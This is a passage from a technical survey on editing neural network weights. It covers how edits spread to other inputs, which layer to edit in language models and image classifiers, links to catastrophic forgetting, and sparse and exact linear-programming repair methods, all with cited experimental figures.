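> s(2x + 1) + s²(x + 1)

The first part is the estimate and the second is its error, which grows with the square of the step. With s = 0.1, the estimated changes are 0.3 at the target and 1.1 at x = 5, and the actual changes are 0.32 and 1.16. With s = 1, the estimated changes are 3 and 11, but the actual changes are 5 and 17.

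The larger step also activates the first unit at inputs where it used to be inactive. The unit becomes ReLU(2x + 1), which switches on at x = −0.5 instead of x = 0. At x = −0.4, K is zero and the rule predicts no change, yet the output rises from 0 to 0.4. A gradient computed before the edit does not show this change, because an inactive ReLU unit has a slope of exactly zero. He and Su's formula avoids the problem by assuming a network so wide that a small step switches only a negligible share of its units on or off.

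For language models, the estimate is good near the original weights. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) compares it with the actual outputs of four models on two tasks and finds errors between 0.0007 and 0.018. The errors were smallest in the two largest models, with 13 and 34 billion parameters. In *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) also report tests supporting the first-order rule for small updates to language models. An edit that must replace a confident answer in a single step may need a larger update.

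Many small weight updates can add up to a large change. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) compare a fine-tuned model with a *linearised* one, which keeps its original gradients throughout training, and prove an upper limit on the gap between the two models' outputs. This limit rises with training time. They recommend a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their starting values. With this penalty, their limit on how far the weights can move levels off instead of growing in proportion to training time. Too strong a penalty, however, can stop the model from learning the new task.

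*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) compares the linearised model with the real one over 100,000 steps of fine-tuning. The experiment used artificial grammars with four levels of rules. Fine-tuning kept only half of the rules at each level, and the researchers tracked how often the model still used the others. The linearised model correctly predicted when the old rules at the lowest level would begin to disappear, but at the higher levels the real model dropped them sooner than the linearised model predicted.

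### Zero spread would mean no generalisation

If K(x, x\*) is zero for every x other than the target x\*, a small correction at x\* leaves all other outputs unchanged. Lan and colleagues call this property *zero forgetting*. A lookup table has it, because each entry is a separate weight and the gradients of two entries share no nonzero components. The property is not ideal, because the correction also leaves wrong answers to paraphrases of the same question unchanged.

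An ordinary network with a smooth activation function cannot have this property if its inputs vary continuously. Its gradients vary continuously with the input, and so does K. At the target, K is the squared length of the gradient, which must be positive for the step to correct anything. K is therefore also positive at all inputs close enough to the target.

Lan and colleagues require only that K be close to zero for inputs dissimilar to the target "in a certain sense". How similarity is defined matters, because a statement and its negation differ by one word, yet when one becomes more probable, the other should become less so. Their gradients should therefore point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. Chang and colleagues measured about 0.85 in current models, including Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, using the gradients of the last block and the output matrix. A small step that makes a statement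 more probable will therefore usually make its negation more probable too.

They would like a kernel that couples facts according to logic. Gradients should be opposite for a negation, equal for a reversed statement (such as "A is the parent of B" and "B is the child of A"), and independent for unrelated facts. They prove that this requires the gradients to separate the pair of things a fact is about from the relation between them. For conclusions that chain two facts together, they prove that no useful set of gradients can guarantee the right result for every small update. An update in a carefully chosen direction might still achieve it.

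### Some directions in weight space affect few inputs

The kernel describes a plain gradient step, which is only one of many ways to change the output at the target. In the two-unit example, suppose the output at x = 1 should rise by 0.3 while the output at x = 5 stays at 8. We can achieve this by raising the first unit's bias by 0.375 and lowering its incoming weight by 0.075. The two changes cancel at x = 5 but not elsewhere, so the output rises by 0.15 at x = 3 and falls by 0.3 at x = 9. It is easy to protect one known input this way, but protecting a whole range of inputs requires a direction in weight space that has little effect on the output at nearly all of them.

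Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, looked for such directions. For each input, they computed the gradient of the difference between the network's output and its output for another, randomly chosen input. They then searched for a set of directions that could approximately rebuild each gradient using only a few directions at a time. If a direction isn't used to rebuild an input's gradient, moving the weights slightly along it should hardly change the output for that input.

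The method was tested on small networks whose inner workings were known. One network compressed five input features into two hidden units and then reconstructed them. The method found five directions, one for each feature, and moving the weights along one of them mainly changed the outputs for inputs where that feature was present. The reconstructions of features that overlapped with it in the hidden layer changed slightly. A harder test used a network with four hidden layers that squared each of five inputs. Moving the weights along one direction again changed mostly the output that direction belonged to. Large moves also affected the other outputs, but much less than the intended one.

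There is less evidence for real networks. Chrisman and colleagues split one attention block of a language model with eight million parameters into 100 directions, and split a block of a small image classifier in the same way. The directions did not account for 40 percent of the gradients in the language model and 23 percent in the classifier. Many directions in the language model had a recognisable role, such as predicting the word after "Once upon". But for these two networks, they listed the inputs that each direction affects most and did not move the weights to measure the side effects.

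## Choosing the layer: whether edits near the output disturb more

Most editing methods change one layer, or a few neighbouring ones, rather than searching the whole of weight space for a harmless direction, so someone has to choose which layers to edit. The evidence is mixed on the common claim that edits near the output disturb unrelated answers most. A sound argument and two 2026 tests on language models support it, but in SqueezeNet, the image classifier that Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired, edits to early layers did far more damage than edits to late ones.

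### How an output-layer edit spreads

In a network with one output, the last layer receives a list of features h(x) for each input x. If an edit changes only the output weights, by Δw, the output at x changes by Δw · h(x). This formula is exact for an edit of any size, because the features stay the same and no nonlinear function follows the last layer.

Suppose the output at the target x\* should rise by 1. Many different edits achieve this. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, points in the same direction as h(x\*), because any part at right angles to h(x\*) would make the edit larger without moving the target. Scaling it so that the target rises by exactly 1 gives Δw = h(x\*) / ‖h(x\*)‖², where ‖h(x\*)‖² is the sum of the squared features. The output at any other input x then changes by

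> h(x) · h(x\*) / ‖h(x\*)‖²

If h(x\*) = (2, 1, 0), its squared length is 5, so the edit adds (0.4, 0.2, 0) to the output weights. At an input with features (1, 1, 3), the output rises by 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The large third feature does not affect the rise because it is zero at the target, so the edit does not change its weight.

ReLU features are never negative, so the inner product of two lists of them can't be negative either. The smallest edit that raises the output at the target therefore never lowers the output at another input. It raises the output at every input that shares an active feature with the target and leaves the rest unchanged. Some outputs can rise more than the target's does. For example, the output at an input with features (4, 2, 3) rises by 2.

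The formula also equals the cosine similarity of the two lists of features, multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. Suppose an edit to the output matrix is the smallest that raises a token's score by 1 after one text. If all texts had features of the same length, Tomihari's measurements in language models would mean that this edit also raises the token's score by more than 0.6 after an average unrelated text. Because the output matrix is the last layer, no later layer can block this change.

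A shift in a score does not always change the answer, however, because a classifier picks the class with the highest score. If the right class leads by 1, a rival's score can rise by 0.6 without changing the answer. An editor also doesn't have to make the smallest edit. Adding (19, 8, −9)/46 to the output weights also raises the target by 1 and leaves the output at features (1, 1, 3) unchanged. But, as in the two-unit example, protecting one known input does little for the others.

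### What later layers do to an early edit

An edit to an early layer changes the features that all later layers receive. Those layers can block the change or amplify it. Suppose that the rest of the network computes y = ReLU(3h − 2) from a single feature h, and that an early edit raises h by 0.2 at every input:

| h before the edit | y before | y after | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
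| 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Where h is 0.2, the later unit stays inactive and the edit has no effect. Where h is 1, the unit triples the change, which is the most it can ever do. This maximum factor is called the *Lipschitz constant*. Multiplying the constants of a stack of layers gives a limit on their total amplification. Ten layers that can each double a change could together multiply it by up to 1,024.

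*ModHiFi* (Kashyap, Murti and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit of this kind for whole networks. The average squared change in the final output is at most a constant times the squared change in the edited layer's output. The constant accounts for how much later layers can amplify the change, and it depends on the architecture, not the data. Convolutional image classifiers satisfy the theorem's main condition. Transformers do not always satisfy it, but *ModHiFi* argues that well-trained ones do.

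This limit is higher for an early edit, because more layers follow it. But it is only an upper limit, and the real change may be much smaller. It also doesn't compare the change at the target with the change at other inputs, and an editor needs that comparison. Blocking helps only if later layers block the change more at unrelated inputs than at the target. In the example above, suppose the target is the input where h is 0.6, and y should rise by 0.6 there. Part of the edit only brings the inactive unit to its threshold, so h has to rise by 0.27. At the input where h is 1, y then rises by 0.8, a third more than at the target.

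An output-layer edit spreads to every input whose features overlap with those of the edited input. An early edit may spread less or more, depending on weights that differ from one network to the next, so the mathematics does not determine which layer is safer to edit.

### Language models lose more when late layers change

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the best-controlled comparison on a language model in an appendix to *LSTMem* on another subject. They divided the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-2B into three bands of eight and edited one band at a time, using facts from ZsRE, a benchmark of factual questions. They changed the attention weights with LoRA, using the same training schedule and the same number of trainable parameters (835,584) for each band. They made 19,086 edits per band, in runs of up to 512, and started each run from the original model.

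Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EtCon*, changed feed-forward weights instead, five layers at a time. They made 1,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and to a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning so that the new facts would also appear in freely written answers. A stronger language model judged the answers.

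| Model | Layers edited | Success at target (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Unrelated questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1–8 | 56.9 | 51.6 | 94.4 |
| | 9–16 | 63.2 | 60.1 | 92.7 |
| | 17–24 | 64.8 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7–11 | 73.5 | 63.1 | 30.2 |
| | 12–16 | 78.1 | 58.3 | 24.1 |
| | 17–21 | 76.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | 5–9 | 88.6 | 53.5 | 17.0 |
| | 13–17 | 79.6 | 42.6 | 16.1 |
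| | 23–27 | 83.0 | 52.9 | 7.3 |

In all three models, editing the latest band of layers gave the lowest score on unrelated questions. The two studies' scores are not comparable, because the unedited Llama model got only 38.6 percent on its locality questions. Editing the earliest band lowered that score by 8.4 points, and editing the latest lowered it by 21.3.

Success rates differed across the bands, and a weaker edit disturbs less. In Qwen3.5-2B, edits to the first eight layers succeeded 8 points less often than edits to the last eight, so part of their better locality may reflect failed edits. Unequal success can't explain the gap between the middle and late bands, where success differed by less than 2 points but the score on unrelated questions differed by 18. It also can't explain why the late band had worse locality than the middle band in Llama, where its success was also lower, or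 why the early band had the best locality in the distilled model, where its success was highest.

The Qwen3.5-2B figures may understate the damage because, during each edit, Shi and colleagues also trained the model to keep the right answer to one unrelated question, then used that same question as the test. Late edits still lost a quarter of these answers. They were also less stable. Five of the 114 runs ended in a model that produced degenerate text, three of them in the late band. The researchers repeated the failed runs with new random seeds, but using the failed runs instead would not change which band had the best overall score.

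The two studies disagree about paraphrases. Edits to later layers generalised better to them in Qwen3.5-2B and worse in Llama. Li and colleagues suggest that when an edit changes only late layers, the early layers keep the old fact and the two conflict, and that reinforcement learning then rewards shortcuts, such as stating the old and new answers together. They observed that late-layer edits led to high rewards in training and worse results in testing, but they did not test the explanation. Because reinforcement learning followed the initial edit, their figures also do not isolate that edit's effect.

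None of these tests edited the output matrix. Layers 17 to 21 of Llama-3-8B are just past the middle of its 32 layers, so the output-layer formula cannot directly explain the results there. The tests support the weaker claim that moving an edit to a later layer of the same model tends to disturb the model more.

### The best layer depends on the model

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested edits at each layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B on five sets of facts, using R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers numbered from 0, success was highest between layers 15 and 19 on each set. Locality was highest at layer 47, the last, on all five sets, with more than 99.5 percent of outputs unchanged.

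This result is weak evidence against the claim that late edits disturb most, because the search for the best locality ignored success, and an edit that does nothing has perfect locality. ROME and its variants make their change where the model reads the subject's name and depend on attention in later layers to carry it to the end of the prompt. No attention follows the last layer, so most edits there probably failed. A comparison with randomly chosen layers also suggests that failed edits raise locality. On ZsRE, random layers of GPT-2 XL averaged 85.4 percent success and 97.0 percent locality, while the layer chosen by the researchers' method reached 98.5 percent success and 95.4 percent locality.

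In the two newer models, the best layer for locality was not consistently early or late. For LLaMA2-7B, it was layer 2, 3, 23, 24 or 30, depending on the facts. For Gemma3-12B, it ranged from the first layer to one of the last. These figures have the same weakness as those for GPT-2 XL, but they make a universal rule about depth unlikely.

The best layers for success were more predictable. They overlapped across sets of facts within a model but differed between models. Datta and colleagues also compared editing every fact at one fixed layer with choosing the best layer for each fact. In LLaMA2-7B, edits on ZsRE succeeded 96.7 percent of the time at the fixed layer and 96.9 percent at the layers chosen for each fact. The gap was wider in GPT-2 XL on WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, where edits succeeded 82.6 percent of the time at the fixed layer and 89.0 percent at the chosen layers.

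### Repairs that succeed at every layer compared

In all of the language-model results, edits succeed more often at some layers than at others, which complicates comparisons between layers. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoided this problem with a method that finds the smallest change to a single layer needed to correct every example, or proves that no such change exists, so the layers they compared all had a success rate of 100 percent. They applied the method to ten layers of SqueezeNet, one at a time. Before the repair, the network classified 93.6 percent of ordinary photographs correctly but misclassified most of those in the repair set.

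| Photographs in the repair set | Drawdown, best layer (points) | Drawdown, worst layer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 39.0 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 40.8 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 51.4 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 58.8 |

Drawdown was consistently low in the late layers and could be very high in the early ones. The worst repair left the network about 35 percent accurate. With 752 photographs, the comparison covers only seven layers, because two others had no solution and the computation for a third timed out.

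One plausible reason is that later layers amplify the changes made by an early repair. Early repairs may also have been harder because the photographs had no common fault, so an early layer had to correct many unrelated errors at once. The method may also contribute, because it uses the decoupled network, in which a repair changes values but never switches a ReLU unit on or off. Later units that were active for an ordinary photograph therefore stay active and pass on the changes from the early repair. In an ordinary network, some of them might switch off.

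On a smaller network, the same method gave the opposite result. This was a three-layer classifier of handwritten digits that failed on images with added fog. The researchers repaired its second and third layers separately, using between 10 and 100 digits, each at every level of fog from none to full:

| Digits in the repair set | Drawdown, layer 2 | Drawdown, layer 3 | Gain on other foggy digits, layer 2 | Gain on other foggy digits, layer 3 |
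|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 30.7 | 32.1 |
| 25 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 35.5 | 38.3 |
| 50 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 38.3 | 44.5 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 42.9 | 46.0 |

(All figures are in percentage points.)

Repairing the last layer reduced accuracy on clean digits two to four times as much as repairing an earlier layer. It also improved accuracy on other foggy digits slightly more, as one would expect if an output-layer edit affects many inputs with similar features. The extra loss usually outweighed the extra gain. With 10 digits repaired, the last layer gained 1.4 points more on foggy images and lost 4.4 points more on clean ones.

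In the same network, the comparison between layers reversed when the edits were not equally successful. Sotoudeh and Thakur also fine-tuned each layer separately, with a penalty on large changes and early stopping. Drawdown was at most 0.3 points for the last layer and 0.4 to 1.9 points for the second. Fine-tuning the last layer did less damage because it had less effect overall. After that fine-tuning, the network got only 56 to 64 percent of the repair examples right, compared with 66 to 71 percent for the second layer, and gained at most 3.6 points on other foggy digits.

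Their third network, ACAS Xu, advises pilots on avoiding collisions and has seven layers. In some situations its advice broke a safety rule. Repairing the last layer fixed the advice in all the situations in the repair set and in 5,176 of 5,466 similar ones. In another 5,466 situations, where the advice had been right, it stayed right. An edit to the output layer can therefore be harmless to the final advice, although the scores behind the advice may have changed without changing which option ranked first.

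The repairs in this case can't be compared across layers, because no change to any other single layer could satisfy the specification. The fine-tuned versions allow a rough comparison, although they still got some of the repair examples wrong and so were not valid repairs. Here too, changes near the output carried over further to similar inputs. Fine-tuning either of the last two layers corrected all the similar situations outside the repair set, while fine-tuning any earlier layer corrected fewer than 10 percent of them. Drawdown stayed below 1 percent whichever layer was fine-tuned.

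### Which layers forget

The idea that late layers are the vulnerable ones draws heavily on research on catastrophic forgetting. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained image classifiers on five kinds of object and then on five others, after which the networks were much worse at the first task. They compared each layer's features before and after the second round of training and found large changes in the late layers but little change in the early ones.

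They then tested whether these changes mattered. In one experiment, they froze the early layers during the second round, and the network learned the second task almost as well. In another, they trained every layer and then reset some of them to their earlier weights. Resetting the late layers restored much more of the performance on the first task than resetting the early ones. The second experiment is stronger evidence, because the first shows only that the new task did not need changes in the early layers, and such changes could still do harm.

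Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, did a similar experiment and found the reverse. They trained VGG-19, a 19-layer network, on two tasks of five classes each and saved the weights after each task. They then combined the early layers saved after one task with the late layers saved after the other.

| Early layers saved after | Late layers saved after | Accuracy on task 1 (%) | Accuracy on task 2 (%) |
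|---|---|---|---|
| task 1 | task 1 | 92.0 | 56.8 |
| task 1 | task 2 | 92.5 | 58.0 |
| task 2 | task 1 | 50.7 | 93.7 |
| task 2 | task 2 | 50.8 | 93.9 |

Exchanging the late layers made almost no difference, while exchanging the early layers lowered performance on the first task by more than 40 points. Masarczyk and colleagues attribute this to a difference they found between the early and late layers of large networks. In VGG-19, a linear classifier using the features from roughly the first seven layers reaches 95 percent of the network's final accuracy. The remaining layers, which they call the *tunnel*, compress those features without adding much. The tunnel seems to compress in the same way for both tasks, so its weights are interchangeable.

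They attribute the conflict with the 2020 results mainly to network size. Ramasesh and colleagues had used a 13-layer network with layers a quarter of their usual width, and a network that small has less room for a tunnel. The tasks also matter, since late layers from the second task did reduce accuracy on the first when the first task had seven classes and the second only three. They conclude that the layer most responsible for forgetting depends on several factors.

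The exchange experiment does not measure how sensitive each layer is to a change of a given size. In ordinary training, the tunnel's weights moved much less than those of the early layers. If the same happened during the second task, exchanging the tunnel had little effect partly because its weights had changed little. The late layers also contributed to the loss by discarding information about the first task that the early layers had kept. With the early layers from the second task, a new linear classifier reached 74.4 percent on the first task when trained directly on their features, but only 56.1 percent when trained on the features at the end of the tunnel.

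Both experiments are indirect evidence about correcting a single image, because they involved retraining the network on a whole second task. Each task also had its own output layer, so the tasks never shared the weights that the output-layer formula describes. The tunnel does suggest which other images an edit to a shared output layer would affect. Masarczyk and colleagues found that the late layers make the features of images in the same class more alike. If two images have nearly identical features, the formula gives a relative change close to 1, so correcting the score of one photograph would change the scores of the whole class by about the same amount.

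### Depth matters less when features do not overlap

Ramasesh and colleagues also analysed a simplified network that keeps its features fixed after the first task and trains only its output weights on the second. Training on each new example then acts like a small edit to the output layer. If the features of an old input are at right angles to those of every new example, the network's output for that input never changes, however long the training lasts.

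Forgetting in this model requires overlap, but overlap alone is not enough to cause it. Training again on the first task's data gives maximum overlap and no forgetting, because the right answers are the same. The researchers expected forgetting to be worst at intermediate similarity, where features overlap but the right answers differ, and their experiments on pairs of image classes supported this. In language models, questions about neighbouring subjects also have overlapping features and different right answers.

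Another experiment reduced the overlap. A network learned to tell two classes apart while also training on a third category of assorted other images. This encouraged it to represent unfamiliar images differently from the two classes, and could reduce how much it forgot when it later learned a new pair. The paper also describes a method that keeps weight changes at right angles to what earlier tasks use and tolerates very large changes in late layers without forgetting. Changing a late layer is therefore risky only to the extent that different tasks share its features.

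An editor can also avoid overlap by deciding which inputs an edit may reach. Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, stored each edit in a separate small LoRA module. The module becomes active only if an input's features are very close to those of an edited example. They tried this at four depths in BERT, a 12-layer language model, on the task of sorting court documents by topic:

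| Layers edited | Accuracy on edited documents (%) | Accuracy on other documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 61 | 96 |
| 3–5 | 68 | 96 |
| 6–8 | 70 | 97 |
| 9–11 | 95 | 97 |

Depth made almost no difference to the other documents, because the modules were seldom active for them. With this kind of editor, then, choosing an early layer does not improve locality. Depth did strongly affect how well the edits themselves worked, and they worked best near the output. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the richer information about meaning in late layers. Editing late layers also took about a third less time.

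### Why the comparisons disagree

The studies held different things equal between layers, and none of them held everything equal:

| Test | Held equal | Free to differ | Most disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, layer bands | training schedule, number of trainable values | success | late layers |
| Llama-3-8B and distilled Qwen-7B | training settings | success | late layers |
| SqueezeNet, exact repair | success (100%) | size of the edit, number of weights | early layers |
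| Foggy digits, exact repair | success (100%) | size of the edit, number of weights | last layer |
| Foggy digits, fine-tuning | training settings | success | second layer |
| VGG-19, exchanged layers | training on the same two tasks | how far each layer moved | early layers |

Training different layers with the same settings does not produce equal edits, since the same number of steps may fully install a fact in one layer and barely affect it in another. It is better to compare layers at equal success, because an editor needs the correction to work and wants to know how much it will disturb other behaviour. But a layer that needs a very large weight change to reach full success will then appear more disruptive, which may be what happened in the early layers of SqueezeNet. Holding the size of the weight change equal would not make the comparison fair either, because weights in different layers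 have different scales and affect the output to different degrees.

Even when the repairs were equally successful, SqueezeNet and the digit classifier gave opposite results. The two cases differ in depth, in what the repair had to achieve, and in how similar the features of the repaired images were to those of ordinary images. An early repair in SqueezeNet had many later layers that could amplify the change, while a repair to the digit classifier's second layer had only one. A foggy digit is also still the same digit, so its final features may overlap heavily with those of clean digits, and an edit to the last layer would then affect those digits too. These explanations fit both results, but no experiment has varied one factor at a time.

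For language models, the evidence suggests that edits to later layers disturb other behaviour more, at least when the edits are always active and change attention or feed-forward weights. But this evidence comes from few models and mostly from one benchmark. For image classifiers, there is no general rule.

### Testing layers before choosing one

Because the answer varies so much, an editor should test several layers of the model. The test needs a sample of typical edits and a set of inputs that should not change, including some that closely resemble the targets. For each layer, the editor increases the strength of the edit, for example by taking more training steps, until a fixed share of the targets, such as 95 percent, is correct. The editor can fairly compare the layers on paraphrases, neighbouring inputs and unrelated inputs only after matching their success rates in this way. A layer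 that never reaches the required rate is excluded, however good its locality looks.

A small sample of facts can be enough to choose the layer. Datta and colleagues set aside about a tenth of each set of facts, chose the layer with the highest success on it, and then edited the rest. For GPT-2 XL on ZsRE, the best layer was 15 on the sample and 19 on the full test, but success at the two layers was 99.6 and 99.9 percent. They compared the layers on success, and a reliable estimate of locality may need more examples.

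Trying every layer of a large model is slow, so they also propose a shortcut. For each layer, they compute the gradients of the loss for the old and new answers with respect to that layer's weights, and take their inner product. They sum these products over the sample and edit the layer with the highest total. This was roughly 30 to 60 times faster than testing every layer, and it usually gave better edits than *causal tracing*, a common way to find the layers where a model recalls a fact. But the shortcut selects layers where a small change in the weights installs the new answer, without checking for side effects. On WikiBio, it raised the success of R-ROME in GPT-2 XL from 68.9 to 74.8 percent compared with causal tracing, while locality fell slightly, from 56.9 to 55.9 percent. The shortcut is useful for making a shortlist of layers, but the editor still has to test them for damage.

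In a language model, the early and middle layers are a sensible place to start. In Qwen3.5-2B, moving the edits from the first band to the middle one gained 6.3 points of success and lost 1.7 points on unrelated questions. Moving them from the middle band to the last gained another 1.7 points of success but lost 18.1 points on unrelated questions. In a deep image classifier, the SqueezeNet results are a reason to try the late layers first. Those trials should include the layer just before the output, because it was the safer choice in the digit network. If the model will receive many edits, the editor should repeat the comparison after a realistic number of edits.

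## Finding the smallest edit, and why small in weights is not small in behaviour

Whichever layer an editor chooses, many different weight changes will correct the target. Picking the smallest does not reliably keep the other outputs the same, whether "smallest" means changing the fewest weights or making the smallest total change. Researchers have tried both, hoping that a network whose weights had hardly changed would behave much as before.

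### Changing only a few weights

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Surgery*, argue that editing fewer weights causes fewer side effects. They support this with a theorem about the perceptron, a single unit that answers "yes" if its weighted sum is positive and "no" otherwise. The theorem considers all the perceptrons that someone could reach by changing m of the d weights. It measures their variety by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs for which these perceptrons can produce every possible combination of answers. Under some technical conditions, this number is at least m and at most

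> 2(m + 1) · log₂(e · d / (m + 1))

where e is about 2.718. If one weight out of 100 changes, the upper limit is about 28.

The theorem limits how many different behaviours the possible edits can produce, but it doesn't limit how much a single edit can change the perceptron's behaviour. For example, if one of the 100 input numbers is always positive, raising its weight far enough turns every "no" into a "yes".

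Zhang and colleagues also experimented on a version of BERT with 110 million weights that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They edited it to classify any negative review containing the meaningless word "cf" as positive. To measure side effects, they calculated a *consistency* score, which compares how well the model did on each ordinary review before and after the edit and equals 1 if nothing changed.

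| Weights changed | How chosen | Success with "cf" (%) | Accuracy on ordinary reviews (%) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | all | 100.0 | 93.3 | 0.70 |
| 10 million | at random | 100.0 | 93.7 | 0.89 |
| 1 million | at random | 100.0 | 93.5 | 0.91 |
| 100,000 | at random | 55.8 | 65.7 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | during training | 100.0 | 93.5 | 0.94 |

The unedited model was 93.6 percent accurate, so editing all the weights barely changed accuracy, though it changed many individual answers. Restricting the edit to a million random weights made it more consistent, as the argument predicts. But with 100,000 random weights, the edit often failed and did far more damage. The 1,000 weights in the last row worked because training had selected them, starting with all the weights and repeatedly resetting those that had moved least.

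On a second set of reviews, the most consistent edit changed 22 million weights. Its consistency score was 0.98, compared with 0.92 for the best edit to 1,000 weights, though it succeeded somewhat less often (92.3 against 99.6 percent). It came from a method that penalised the total size of the changes rather than the number of weights changed.

### Why the smallest edit is hard to compute

Goldberger and colleagues (2020) used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, to find the smallest change to a network's output layer. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, the search takes exponential time, and on the collision-avoidance network ACAS Xu it could repair only three points after running for a few days.

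In earlier layers, coupling makes the search harder still, because it isn't known in advance which units will be active at the repaired inputs. With 100 units and one input, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. Finding an exact repair of even a single layer is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

### Separate weights for boundaries and values

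Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this search with their decoupled network, which contains two copies of the original. One copy, the *activation channel*, keeps the original weights and determines which ReLU units are active for each input. The other, the *value channel*, computes the output. Each of its units passes on its sum, even a negative one, if its counterpart in the activation channel is active, and otherwise outputs zero. Before any edit, the decoupled network gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

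The editor then changes one layer of the value channel. For any given input, this layer receives the same features as before, so its sums change in proportion to the weight changes. The activation channel has already settled which later units are active, so the later layers only multiply these changes by fixed numbers and add them up. If Δ is the list of weight changes and J(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to that layer's weights, then

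> new output at x = old output at x + J(x) · Δ

This is the same first-order rule, but in a decoupled network it is exact for an edit of any size. It is exact only if the edit is confined to one layer, because editing two would multiply unknown changes by each other. For a smooth activation function such as tanh, the value channel uses the function's tangent line at the point the activation channel has reached.

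A requirement such as "the score for squirrel must be higher than the score for sea lion" now becomes a linear inequality in the weight changes. Finding the smallest changes that satisfy a set of linear inequalities is a *linear program*, which standard software can solve in polynomial time. "Smallest" can mean the lowest sum or the lowest maximum of the absolute changes.

Sotoudeh and Thakur demonstrate this on the one-input network from earlier, y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1). They want the output at x = 0.5, currently −0.5, to lie between −1 and −0.8, and the output at x = 1.5, currently −1, to lie between −0.2 and 0. Let Δ₂ be the change to the weight inside the first ReLU, Δ₃ the change to the weight inside the second, and Δ₄ the change to the second unit's bias. (Δ₁ belongs to the unit that is active only for negative x.) The conditions are

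> −1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.8
>
> −0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0

The first condition requires Δ₂ to be at least 0.6. That lowers the output at 1.5 from −1 to −1.9, so the second unit has to raise it by at least 1.7. Each unit of Δ₃ raises it by 1.5 and each unit of Δ₄ by only 1, so the cheapest way is to change the weight alone, by 1.7/1.5, or about 1.13. The smallest repair is therefore Δ₂ = 0.6 and Δ₃ = 1.13, with the bias unchanged. Its effects are:

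| x | Output before | Output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (target) | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| just below 1 | −1 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| just above 1 | −1 | −0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 (target) | −1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.07 | 1.07 |

Both targets are now within their ranges, and the boundary between the linear regions is still at x = 1. But the output jumps there from −1.6 to −0.47. An ordinary ReLU unit switches on where its sum is zero, so its contribution starts at zero. In the decoupled network, the activation channel switches the second unit on at x = 1, where its sum in the value channel is already 1.13.

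The edit is also still global. The change keeps growing above x = 1.5 and would exceed 53 at x = 100. Fu and Li criticise decoupled repair both for making the network's function discontinuous and for being unable to isolate the change to one faulty input.

The fixed boundaries make it possible to repair infinitely many inputs at once. The output is linear within each region, so if it meets a linear condition at the region's corners, it meets it everywhere between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur used this to repair whole areas of ACAS Xu's input space in under 30 seconds, by reducing them to more than 150,000 corner points.

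### Exact repair compared with fine-tuning

In Sotoudeh and Thakur's largest SqueezeNet test, exact repair of the best layer caused 5.3 points of drawdown, compared with 13.4 or 15.4 for fine-tuning the whole network. The repair took 8.5 minutes, while fine-tuning took 1.5 to 2.5 hours. The drawdown comparison is somewhat biased towards exact repair, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same photographs they used to measure drawdown.

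On ACAS Xu, the exact repair broke no correct advice, but fine-tuning broke 650 of the 5,466 correct pieces of advice tested. Fine-tuning also failed at the repair itself, increasing the number of sampled repair points with wrong advice from 3 to 181.

The two methods are closer on the digit classifier. After learning from 100 digits at various levels of fog, a carefully fine-tuned network lost 3.2 points on clean digits and gained 60.0 on other foggy ones. Of the exact repairs to the second and third layers, one lost more than that on clean digits and the other lost less, but both gained at least 14 points less on foggy ones. So the smallest edit that corrects the given examples may improve similar ones less than a larger edit would. But with a learning rate five times as high, fine-tuning lost 31.4 points on clean digits, and on another set of examples it never recovered from a bad start.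 The exact method has no such settings to tune, and its guarantee covers every level of fog on the repaired digits.

*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), which repaired flaws in small networks that make clinical decisions, also found that fine-tuning depends heavily on its settings. Fine-tuning with the networks' original training schedule repaired all 18 networks in every run, in about three seconds each. On the pilot networks, fine-tuning with different settings caught only 28 to 45 percent of the hidden faulty cases after 1,000 steps.

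The same study had a language model edit the weights directly. This removed all 16 flaws that it had detected, and 14 of the 16 repairs broke no correct decisions. The other two broke 2 and 18 of about 420,000 decisions. A scripted repair, which had the advantage of being given the broken rule, also fixed every network, but it broke correct decisions in 6 of the 18. Gradient training failed to repair the pilot networks when the researchers confined it to the units that the language model had edited, so knowing which few units to change was not enough.

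### When the smallest edits ruin a network

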